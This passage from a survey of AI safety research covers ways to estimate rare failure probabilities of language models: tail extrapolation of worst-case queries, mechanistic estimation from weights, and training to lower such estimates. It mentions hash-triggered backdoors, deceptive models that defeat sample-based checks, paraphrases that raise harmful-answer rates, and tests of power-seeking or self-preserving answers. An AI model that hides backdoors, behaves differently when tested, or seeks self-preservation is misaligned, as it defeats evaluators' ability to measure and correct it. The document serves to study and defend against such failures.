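| Markov chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to rewrite endings | No, but needs a guiding score | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, in the later test | Readability and probability; chosen words in the later test | 8 million; 120 million in the later test | Walks that never reach a failure |
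| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Logits of two models | No, but needs a less safe model | None; the test only sorted requests | Compliance with harmful requests | 4 billion | A trend that bends |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities of two versions | No, but training must have changed the failure rate | A few in 100,000, from at least five failures | Insecure code | 8 billion | A trend that bends; errors in the slope |

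The methods can't be ranked fairly by their reported savings, because a method tested at a probability of 10⁻⁸ has far more room to beat naive sampling than one tested at 10⁻⁴. The figures also measure different things: the 800-fold saving accounts for training, the 10- to 20-fold saving is measured in samples, and the 30-fold saving is for sorting requests.

The quality of the reference values matters more. The tests at one in a billion were possible only because the events were so simple. Whether a word appears can be checked exactly, and the model's token probabilities provide a shortcut for finding how likely it is to appear. That shortcut would also be the best way to estimate these probabilities in practice, so the events are useful for testing an estimator but don't need one. The insecure-code tests are closer to a real problem. A program grades the answers consistently, but getting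 a reference value still requires counting failures.

When answers are in ordinary language, an AI judge decides which ones are harmful, and its mistakes limit how small a probability the tester can measure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the judge wrongly flags one in every 50,000 harmless answers. The measured rate will be about 21 in a million, nearly all of it from the judge's mistakes, and drawing more samples won't correct this error.

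Importance sampling can make such mistakes harder to interpret. An unsafe proposal writes mostly harmful answers, so it may rarely write the harmless ones that the judge would flag. Its estimate could then be close to the true one in a million while the reference count is 21 times higher, which would make the better estimate look worse. A poor estimate can also look accurate if the judge misses a kind of harm that the original model produces and the proposal doesn't. To compare estimates with the truth at these probabilities, someone would have to check the flagged answers by hand, along with a sample of those the judge didn't flag.

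## Can test results forecast the worst answer among millions of queries?

Test results can forecast the worst answer if the risk of the worst queries keeps growing beyond the test set as it did within it. When researchers generated all the queries by one method, most forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. On one collection of real users' prompts, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models tested.

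The methods in the previous section estimate how likely a model is to fail on one prompt. A deployed model receives millions of prompts, and a few may be much riskier than any that the testers tried. Suppose a tester calls a query dangerous if the model fails on it at least 10% of the time, and a share s of all queries is dangerous. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one failure also gives the chance that n independent queries include at least one dangerous one:

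1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s at one in 10,000, this is 63% for 10,000 queries and 99.995% for 100,000.

The hard part is finding s. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 queries and the model fails on the worst of them 2% of the time. For any threshold above 2%, the observed share of dangerous queries is zero, and putting s = 0 into the formula gives a risk of zero, however large n is. But a count of zero in the test doesn't show that the true share is zero. To estimate s above that threshold, the tester has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

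### Extending a line past the worst query

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to its central theorem, the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of only three families of distribution under fairly general conditions.

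Jones and colleagues assume that language model risks belong to one of these, the Gumbel family. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure p, the probability of the bad behaviour, for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high as each. For the i-th highest, this is i/(m + 1).
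4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the result back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The conversion in the second step spreads probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so the extended line can never forecast a probability above 1. A straight line in these units also has a simple meaning. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is one-half:

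| Queries | Probability on the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

The forecast is very sensitive to the slope. If the first probability were 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸, the logarithm would shrink by a third at each step instead of a half. The predicted number of queries needed to include one on which the model fails half the time would then rise from about 5 million to about 2.4 billion. With only ten points, chance alone can easily change the slope by this much.

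Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training. A language model's training loss falls along a predictable curve as training continues, and looking for the worst of more and more queries is a bit like further optimisation. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that scores following a bell curve also belong to the Gumbel case, yet their tail bends when plotted this way.

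### How close the forecasts came

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. Jones and colleagues removed any query that already contained the answer's keyword. They divided the rest into small test sets and large simulated deployments, and compared the forecasts made from the test sets with what happened in the deployments. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. In a separate experiment, they varied Claude's instructions and measured how often it chose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions.

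As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors:

| Quantity forecast | Queries tested | Queries in deployment | Error, line | Error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a fixed harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47-fold | 235-fold |
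| Chance that at least one answer is that sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 19-fold | 333-fold |
| Share of queries that make a keyword likelier than a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | – | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Highest probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

For the harmful sentences, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, but the average error was 47-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The average error fell from about 100-fold with 100 test queries to about 22-fold with 1,000. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

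The multiple-choice forecasts look much better partly because the highest probabilities were already large, so the forecasts could hardly be off by a large factor. In the hard cases, where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the forecast missed by 0.14 on average, not far below the bell curve's 0.18.

Forecasts can also help direct an adversarial search. Jones and colleagues considered a red team choosing between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

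None of these simulated deployments was more than 1,000 times larger than its test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, since the extra distance looks modest on a logarithmic plot. But the effect of any error in the slope or bend in the tail grows with that distance.

### Fixed sentences as stand-ins for harm

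For the first two rows of the table, the researchers wrote each harmful sentence in advance. The one for chlorine gas named two household products to mix. Measuring a fixed sentence takes little compute, because a single pass through the model gives its exact probability, however small. But as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that named the same products in the opposite order would be just as harmful and wouldn't count. The keyword measure is less strict about wording, but it assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

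A stand-in that was always, say, 1,000 times less likely than real harm would be easy to correct for. The slope is a bigger concern, because a query that dictates the format of the answer could make one particular sentence far more likely without making harmful information any more likely. The forecast could then accurately predict the probability of that sentence but still be wrong about the probability of harm.

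Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained the keyword. They then used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the keyword for any query in a deployment of at most 10,000. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the test set gave an error of a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in testing and above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below one in 500, and the keyword could also appear in a harmless answer.

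Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentences with their own estimates of harm, which need fewer samples. Those estimates also have errors, and choosing the ten highest tends to select ones that are too high by chance.

Testing more queries doesn't make up for sampling each one too little. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove this for a closely related problem. A model makes n attempts at each of many tasks, and the evaluator wants to know how often all of a larger number of attempts, k, would fail. Different mixtures of easy and hard tasks can give identical results up to n attempts and different results after that, so even an unlimited supply of tasks doesn't generally settle the answer. They illustrate this with public data containing 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and coding problems. With only 16 attempts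 per problem, the failure rate after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and over 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the estimate in one case became almost exact. Fitting a curve would have given a single figure in every case, but that figure would have depended on the choice of curve as well as the data.

### Bends and missing kinds of query

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the straight-line forecast assumes that the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be riskiest.

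Part of the forecast's error is noise from fitting a line to a few points. With ten points, this noise pushes the forecast upwards on average, which fits the finding that most of Jones and colleagues' errors were overestimates. A bend in the tail can push the forecast either way. If the test leaves out a kind of query, the forecast will be too low, sometimes by a lot.

Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a very risky kind. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will almost certainly contain some. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them doesn't reflect the risky kind. Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops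 suddenly, and shallow measurements wouldn't reveal it.

Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they used 44 test prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

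These figures make the method look somewhat worse than it is. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 test queries, and each factor comes from the test size at which that model's forecast was worst. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the length or toxicity of the reply, and found that the forecasts were mostly too high. But a larger test set didn't reliably reduce the error. For a similar offensive-word score, the forecasts were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A tester therefore can't correct for the error by adding a fixed safety margin in one direction.

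They propose fine-tuning the model until a straight line fits its risks better. On WildChat, a gentle version of this training cut the squared error to about a third for a model with 600 million parameters.

The slope also depends on where the queries came from. Pernice and Aranguri remark that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may have more to do with how the prompts in a dataset vary than with the model's own spread of answers. The same model could therefore have a different slope on queries from another source, which is a separate issue from whether real users will resemble the test set.

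### How much rewording matters

Angell and colleagues measured how much a query's risk depends on its exact wording. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimate for this request was 5.0 × 10⁻¹², as mentioned earlier. Its estimate for the riskiest paraphrase, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

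Ordinary sampling confirms that wording matters. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5% of the requests in their original wording, and to 31% when each request used the wording with the highest estimated risk. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

They then used the paraphrases to test a forecast, randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. For each risk threshold, they put the share of evaluation paraphrases above it into the formula at the start of this section. They report that the predictions closely matched the deployment set.

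This was an easy test. Angell and colleagues describe no step that kept all paraphrases of a request in the same set. If they split the paraphrases without regard to request, there is about a 96% chance that all 309 requests had paraphrases in both sets. The "unseen" queries would then be new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. Two large random samples from one pool also tend to have similar distributions, however the model behaves. Although Angell and colleagues cite extreme value theory, they used only observed frequencies, so their forecast is zero for any threshold above the riskiest paraphrase in the evaluation set. The deployment set was only 2.3 times larger, so the test was unlikely to reveal this limitation.

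The rewording results show why extrapolating from a small test set is risky. A set with one wording of each request can give Phi-4 a score of 5 × 10⁻¹² on a topic where an ordinary user who phrases the question slightly differently faces odds of one in 700. Adding paraphrases helps, but 25 versions of 309 requests contain much less information than 7,725 separate requests would. If the ten highest scores all come from two or three requests, the fitted line mostly describes how risk varies among wordings of those requests, so it predicts poorly for a request on a new subject. Angell and colleagues' data would allow a harder test, in which the forecaster sees every wording of some requests and predicts the worst wording of the others.

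## Can a failure probability be calculated from the weights without sampling?

Yes, it can for some networks with random weights. In 2026, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) estimated the probability of rare outputs from such networks without running any inputs through them. Their estimates were more accurate than those from naive sampling with the same amount of computation. No one has yet done this for a trained language model, and for some networks the weights alone are probably not enough.

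A mechanistic estimate is a probability deduced from a network's weights and a description of its input distribution. Methods such as QLD still learn the distribution of activations from sample runs, whereas a mechanistic method calculates that distribution, so its estimate doesn't depend on unseen cases resembling sampled ones.

### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Calculating the exact probability is infeasible for most networks, so mechanistic methods need simplifying assumptions. The main one is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu tried to formalise in 2022. Under this presumption, researchers assume events are unrelated unless they know of a reason for a connection, and revise the estimate when they find one.

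In a small logic puzzle from the Alignment Research Center, five switches are on or off at random, and three rules must all hold. Each rule concerns three of the switches and rules out one of their eight possible settings, so it holds with probability 7/8. If the rules were independent, all three would hold with probability (7/8)³, or about 67%. In fact, they all hold in 20 of the 32 possible settings of the five switches, or 62.5%. The estimate is slightly too high because no setting breaks more than one rule. Someone who notices this can get the exact answer by subtracting 3/8 from 1.

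With the same assumption, we can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. In another of ARC's examples, a catastrophe detector flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 directions at once. Suppose each direction depends on a separate feature of the model, and each feature is active 1% of the time. Multiplying the 20 probabilities, as in the three-neuron example, gives 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

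As with QLD, hidden connections between features can make the estimate badly wrong, and most of the work is finding their common causes. For example, if one input in a million activates all 20 features, the estimate is too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴.

The assumption seems safe for hash functions. The earlier estimate that the hash-triggered model fails on about one input in 10³⁰ treats each of the 100 required zeros as an independent coin flip. Anyone can check this reasoning on shorter runs of zeros, since about one input in 1,000 should have a hash that starts with ten zeros, and about one in a million should have a hash that starts with 20. There is no proof that the pattern continues to 100, but there is also no reason to expect a good hash function to deviate from it.

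### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) compares the difference between mechanistic estimation and sampling to that between deduction and induction. Suppose an estimator starts with only an argument suggesting that a network always outputs 0, then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average output of about 1, but a mechanistic method would give 100/2ⁿ, because the runs establish the output for only those 100 inputs and the estimator has no argument connecting them to the rest.

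That answer is badly wrong if the network really does always output 1. But extrapolating from the samples means assuming that whatever caused the first 100 results also applies to other inputs, without knowing what the cause was. A deceptive model violates this assumption. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center extends the rule to every component of a model. For instance, a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to assume that they are correlated in general.

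The essay makes an exception for the input distribution, which has to be measured because no calculation can show how many people ask a chatbot for homework help. It argues that measuring is safe here because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world's data in this way.

### Passing a bell curve through a layer

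The simplest mechanistic method for a neural network describes the activations at each layer as a multivariate Gaussian, which needs only a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair. In the first of its two steps, a typical layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W. This changes the mean from μ to Wμ and the covariance from Σ to WΣWᵀ, with no approximation.

The second step applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a neuron whose input has mean m and standard deviation s, the mean output is

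m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With m = 0 and s = 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. It no longer follows a bell curve, because it is exactly zero half the time. The method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, then moves on to the next layer. At the end, it reads the failure probability from the last Gaussian.

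This replacement does the most damage in the tails. Suppose a neuron adds up the outputs of 100 independent ReLU neurons like the one above, and the model fails when the total is more than five standard deviations above its mean:

| Description of the total | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With a correction for skewness | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| With the next correction as well | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
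| True value | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The Gaussian estimate is 11 times too low because ReLU outputs are skewed, with a long tail on the high side, and a sum of 100 of them is still somewhat skewed.

### Refining the description with cumulants

The corrections in the table use statistics called cumulants. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the variances and covariances, which together determine a Gaussian. A third cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), is what remains of the average of XYZ after subtracting the part that the means and covariances explain. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

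Third cumulants can reveal connections that covariances miss. Suppose X and Y are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But all three are +1 together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent. Their third cumulant is 1, whereas it would be zero if they were independent.

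In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), ARC researchers turned this into an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks that alternate weight matrices and activation functions. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, each variance is 1 and everything else is zero.
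2. At each weight matrix, compute the new cumulants exactly, as weighted sums of the old ones.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function with polynomials, use them to estimate the new cumulants, and drop those above order K.
4. At the output, report the first cumulant, which is the mean.

If the last function in the network outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, that mean is the failure probability.

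The third step needs care. If two neurons have Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, ρ is typically about 1/16 for two different neurons. The second term is then a fiftieth of the first, so cutting the series short causes little error. For a neuron paired with itself, ρ is 1 and the second term is about a third of the first, so cutting the series short leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cases with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this treatment and a related correction, the algorithm stopped improving with width.

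The computing resources needed grow quickly with the order of the cumulants. For a network of width n = 256, the table of second cumulants has 65,536 entries, the third has about 17 million and the fourth has 4.3 billion. Many entries are duplicates because the order of the neurons doesn't matter. From the third order onwards, a compressed format reduces the resources needed by a factor of about n.

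### Beating sampling on random networks

For a network of width n, the algorithm with K = 2 takes about as much compute as running n samples, but its error is comparable to that of n² samples, ignoring constant factors and depth. Wu and colleagues proved more generally that naive sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so the speedup is proportional to the width.

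The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when the error target is of order 1/n² or smaller. It also concerns the average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be much worse.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the algorithm's advantage over naive sampling depended heavily on depth. With two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the best versions of the algorithm. With four, it needed 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm compared less favourably on running time, because a small share of its operations took up most of the time.

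In a separate experiment on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that the input to a neuron in the last hidden layer of networks with four hidden layers would exceed 3. Tracking cumulants up to the third order took as much compute as running 5,695 samples. With that much compute, naive sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than this threshold, or about 2 in a million. Naive sampling would need over six million samples to match this. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

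This result is much better than what activation extrapolation achieved on language models, but the problem was also much easier. The inputs were Gaussian, the weights had no learned structure, and a failure meant that a single number crossed a threshold.

### What happens in deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks on a fixed computing budget. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The first main round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the next round's networks wider (1,024 neurons) and shallower (16 layers) to help methods based on cumulants.

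One contestant compared a sampling-free method with sampling across a range of sizes, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* (2026). The figures below are the sampling-free method's squared error divided by that of sampling, so anything below 1 is a win for the sampling-free method:

| Depth | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
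| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

Estimates become less accurate in deeper networks because each layer adds approximation error to that from earlier layers. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's digest of the published entries, reports that errors in the estimated means pass from layer to layer almost unchanged, so they accumulate. It also cites a measurement in which the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32.

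Results were much better on the wider networks of the second round. During that round, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* (2026) that ARC's covariance method had a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third cumulants reduced the error to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ but took about 21 times as much computation. Adding an approximation to part of the fourth cumulants, which took little computation, halved the remaining error. On the contest's score, which combines error and computation, 504aldo's method was about 200 times better than pure sampling.

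The contest doesn't show that these methods would work on GPT-like models. Those models are also wide, but their weights aren't random, and their layers include attention, which the contest's networks don't have.

### Could a mechanistic method always match sampling?

ARC conjectures that a failure probability could be calculated from the weights without sampling, if the method also receives enough information about the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. For any type of network, there should be a mechanistic estimator that takes as input the weights and an "explanation", a string of data roughly no longer than the weights. Given the same amount of time as sampling, the estimator should have no larger a squared error. The explanation is meant for the algorithm, and people might find it as hard to read as the weights.

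The principle as stated so far would allow an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC rules this out by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The argument for the principle is that a surprising result must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and simple reasoning suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must come from some structure in the circuit. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the estimator had an explanation of which bits matter, it could check those combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work that sampling takes.

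Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. ARC's evidence is that the principle seems to hold in a list of cases and that no convincing counterexample is known.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. For any probability below about 1/n, always answering zero has a smaller expected squared error than sampling with n runs, so an estimator could match sampling without detecting the risk. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured ones, including trained networks, and the principle's usefulness for safety depends on this being true.

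### When a network repeats a calculation

Describing a network one layer at a time can produce large errors even when the network is tiny. ARC's example uses a function h that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern too complicated to predict. The first layer calculates h(x) and passes both x and h(x) to the second layer. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values are equal. They always are, so the true probability that the network outputs 1 is 100%.

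A layer-by-layer estimate gives 0.5 because, after the first layer, it keeps separate descriptions of x and the stored value but not the fact that one came from the other. It therefore treats the second layer as comparing two independent coin flips.

A single error of a factor of two would hardly matter, but such errors multiply. Suppose a network made 20 comparisons of this kind, each with a different function, and failed only when all 20 pairs matched. It would fail on every input, but the layer-by-layer estimate of its failure probability would be about one in a million. More cumulants wouldn't help unless they captured the link between x and h(x), which could involve all the bits of x at once. ARC concludes that an estimator has to consider all the layers together to detect when two of them do the same calculation.

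### Activations that no input could produce

As with QLD, a probability distribution over all of a network's activations might include combinations that no input could produce. These could make the estimate wrong by any amount, because a network can contain checks that its own activations are consistent. Impossible combinations might fail these checks, which real activations always pass, so the estimator would predict failures that never happen.

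Allowing only combinations that some input produces would remedy this, but the estimate could then be above zero only if a failing input exists, because it would be the exact failure probability for some distribution of inputs. ARC gives an example where this is too strict. Suppose a function with N possible inputs has a 50% chance of always returning 0 and a 50% chance of returning 1 for exactly one input, and it is computationally infeasible to tell which case holds. A sensible estimate of the probability that a random input returns 1 is 1/(2N). Under the strict rule, the estimate would have to be 0 unless the estimator could establish that the special input exists, which mechanistic estimation was supposed to make unnecessary.

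ARC suggests tracking only summary statistics instead of describing a full distribution, even though these statistics might contradict one another in ways that nobody has noticed. Cumulant propagation already does something like this. An algorithm that stops at the third order treats all higher cumulants as zero, although no real distribution with a nonzero third cumulant has this property. This works well on random networks, but it doesn't solve the problem of networks that check their own consistency.

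### Why accuracy can't be guaranteed

Logic puzzles like the one with five switches become very hard when there are many switches and rules. Deciding whether any setting satisfies all the rules is a problem called 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time. A network could fail exactly when its input solves such a puzzle, so any method that could always tell a zero failure probability from a tiny positive one would also solve 3-SAT. Accurate estimation is therefore at least NP-hard.

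This rules out a method that is fast and accurate for every possible network, but estimates can still be right on average. With C rules, the presumption of independence gives a probability of (7/8)ᶜ that a random setting satisfies them all. ARC points out that this is the average over randomly generated puzzles. (7/8)ᶜ is therefore a reasonable estimate for a randomly generated puzzle, even though computing the true probability for that puzzle is infeasible. The estimate is no longer reasonable if someone chose the puzzle because it has a solution.

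A hidden backdoor is a case of this kind. The model described earlier contains only the hash of a secret phrase and misbehaves when an input has that hash. Suppose the phrase is five tokens long and the inputs are random five-token strings. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the true failure probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that treated the stored 256-bit hash as random would give 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. It could correct this error if given the information that the hash came from a five-token phrase, even without the phrase itself. Hilton cites backdoors as the standard reason why an estimator may need advice in addition to the weights.

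*A Mike's-Eye View* notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. If someone scrambled a model's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless in the worst case.

### Using what the training process "knew"

ARC replies that an estimator doesn't have to work from the finished weights. If training produced a dangerous model, the training process contained the information needed to produce it. ARC proposes starting with an estimate that treats the network as random, then updating it during training to account for each change to the weights. The aim is for the estimator to have at least as much relevant information as the training process or the model itself. A model that sometimes acted to cause a catastrophe would have to detect an opportunity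 to do so, and the estimator would try to use the same information.

The strongest form of the matching principle is that for any training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run and produces the advice an estimator needs. Running both would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

This partly answers the complexity objection, because NP-hardness concerns problems given without any history, and a developer has the training history of its own model. But the reply doesn't help someone who downloads finished weights from a stranger, and even a developer would have to turn the record of training into something an estimator can use. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The training program and its random seed fully determine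 the weights, so in a sense they explain everything about the network, but using that explanation directly would mean repeating the whole training run. The essay tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs that produce the network, each longer but faster than the last.

ARC has tried to apply these ideas to a very simple trained network with one wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. Ordinary cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even there, because it drops the high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest. ARC plans to supply extra tables of numbers as advice, which it believes an algorithm could learn during training. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution, because adding up the contributions from those tables was still too slow in some cases.

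The method would have to handle much more in real systems. At Hilton's talk, an audience member pointed out that dangerous behaviour would probably unfold over many steps. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover a model's repeated sampling and any programs it ran along the way, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious". *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure. It adds that solving some good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

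## Does training a model to lower the estimate achieve more than adversarial training?

It could, but only if the estimate can reflect failures that no search has found. Nobody has yet reported training a language model to lower such an estimate. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, lowering it is essentially adversarial training.

Wu and Hilton propose estimating the failure probability, then adjusting the network's weights to make the estimate smaller, which could be called estimate minimisation. Gradient descent can do this if the estimate is a differentiable function of the weights. What the model learns then depends on which cases contribute to the gradient.

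### Lowering an importance sampling estimate

Suppose the proposal supplies N inputs, each with an importance weight w(x). A yes-or-no failure has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the network usually doesn't change the answer. So let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on x. The estimate and its gradient are

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(x) f(x),

∇μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(x) f(x) ∇ln f(x).

Each term in the gradient makes the model less likely to fail on one sampled input. This is adversarial training, except that the importance weights give more influence to failures that are more likely under the original distribution. If f(x) is practically zero for every input sampled from the proposal, the gradient is practically zero too, and the model learns almost nothing.

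*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a method of this kind for image classifiers, where a failure is a wrong label after random noise is added. The sampler picks noisy images with a high loss more often, and importance weights correct for this. If one image is overrepresented about 20 times more than another, it gets 5% of the weight and the other gets 95%. Ordinary adversarial training would weight the two equally. The paper reports that the method consistently made classifiers more reliable under noise.

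Their guarantee is weak for rare failures. The training lowers the average loss on noisy images. A wrongly labelled image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the failure probability can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. But correctly labelled images also add to the average, which loosens this bound. An average loss of 0.01 would only show that the failure probability is at most about 1.4%, even if the true figure were one in a billion.

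A larger comparison suggests that aiming directly at the failure probability is no sure way to beat adversarial training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 image classifiers. These are their results for one network design on a standard set of small photographs:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Failures, weak noise | Failures, strong noise | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
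|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| On random noise, stressing high losses | 89.9% | 1.3% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 46.3% |

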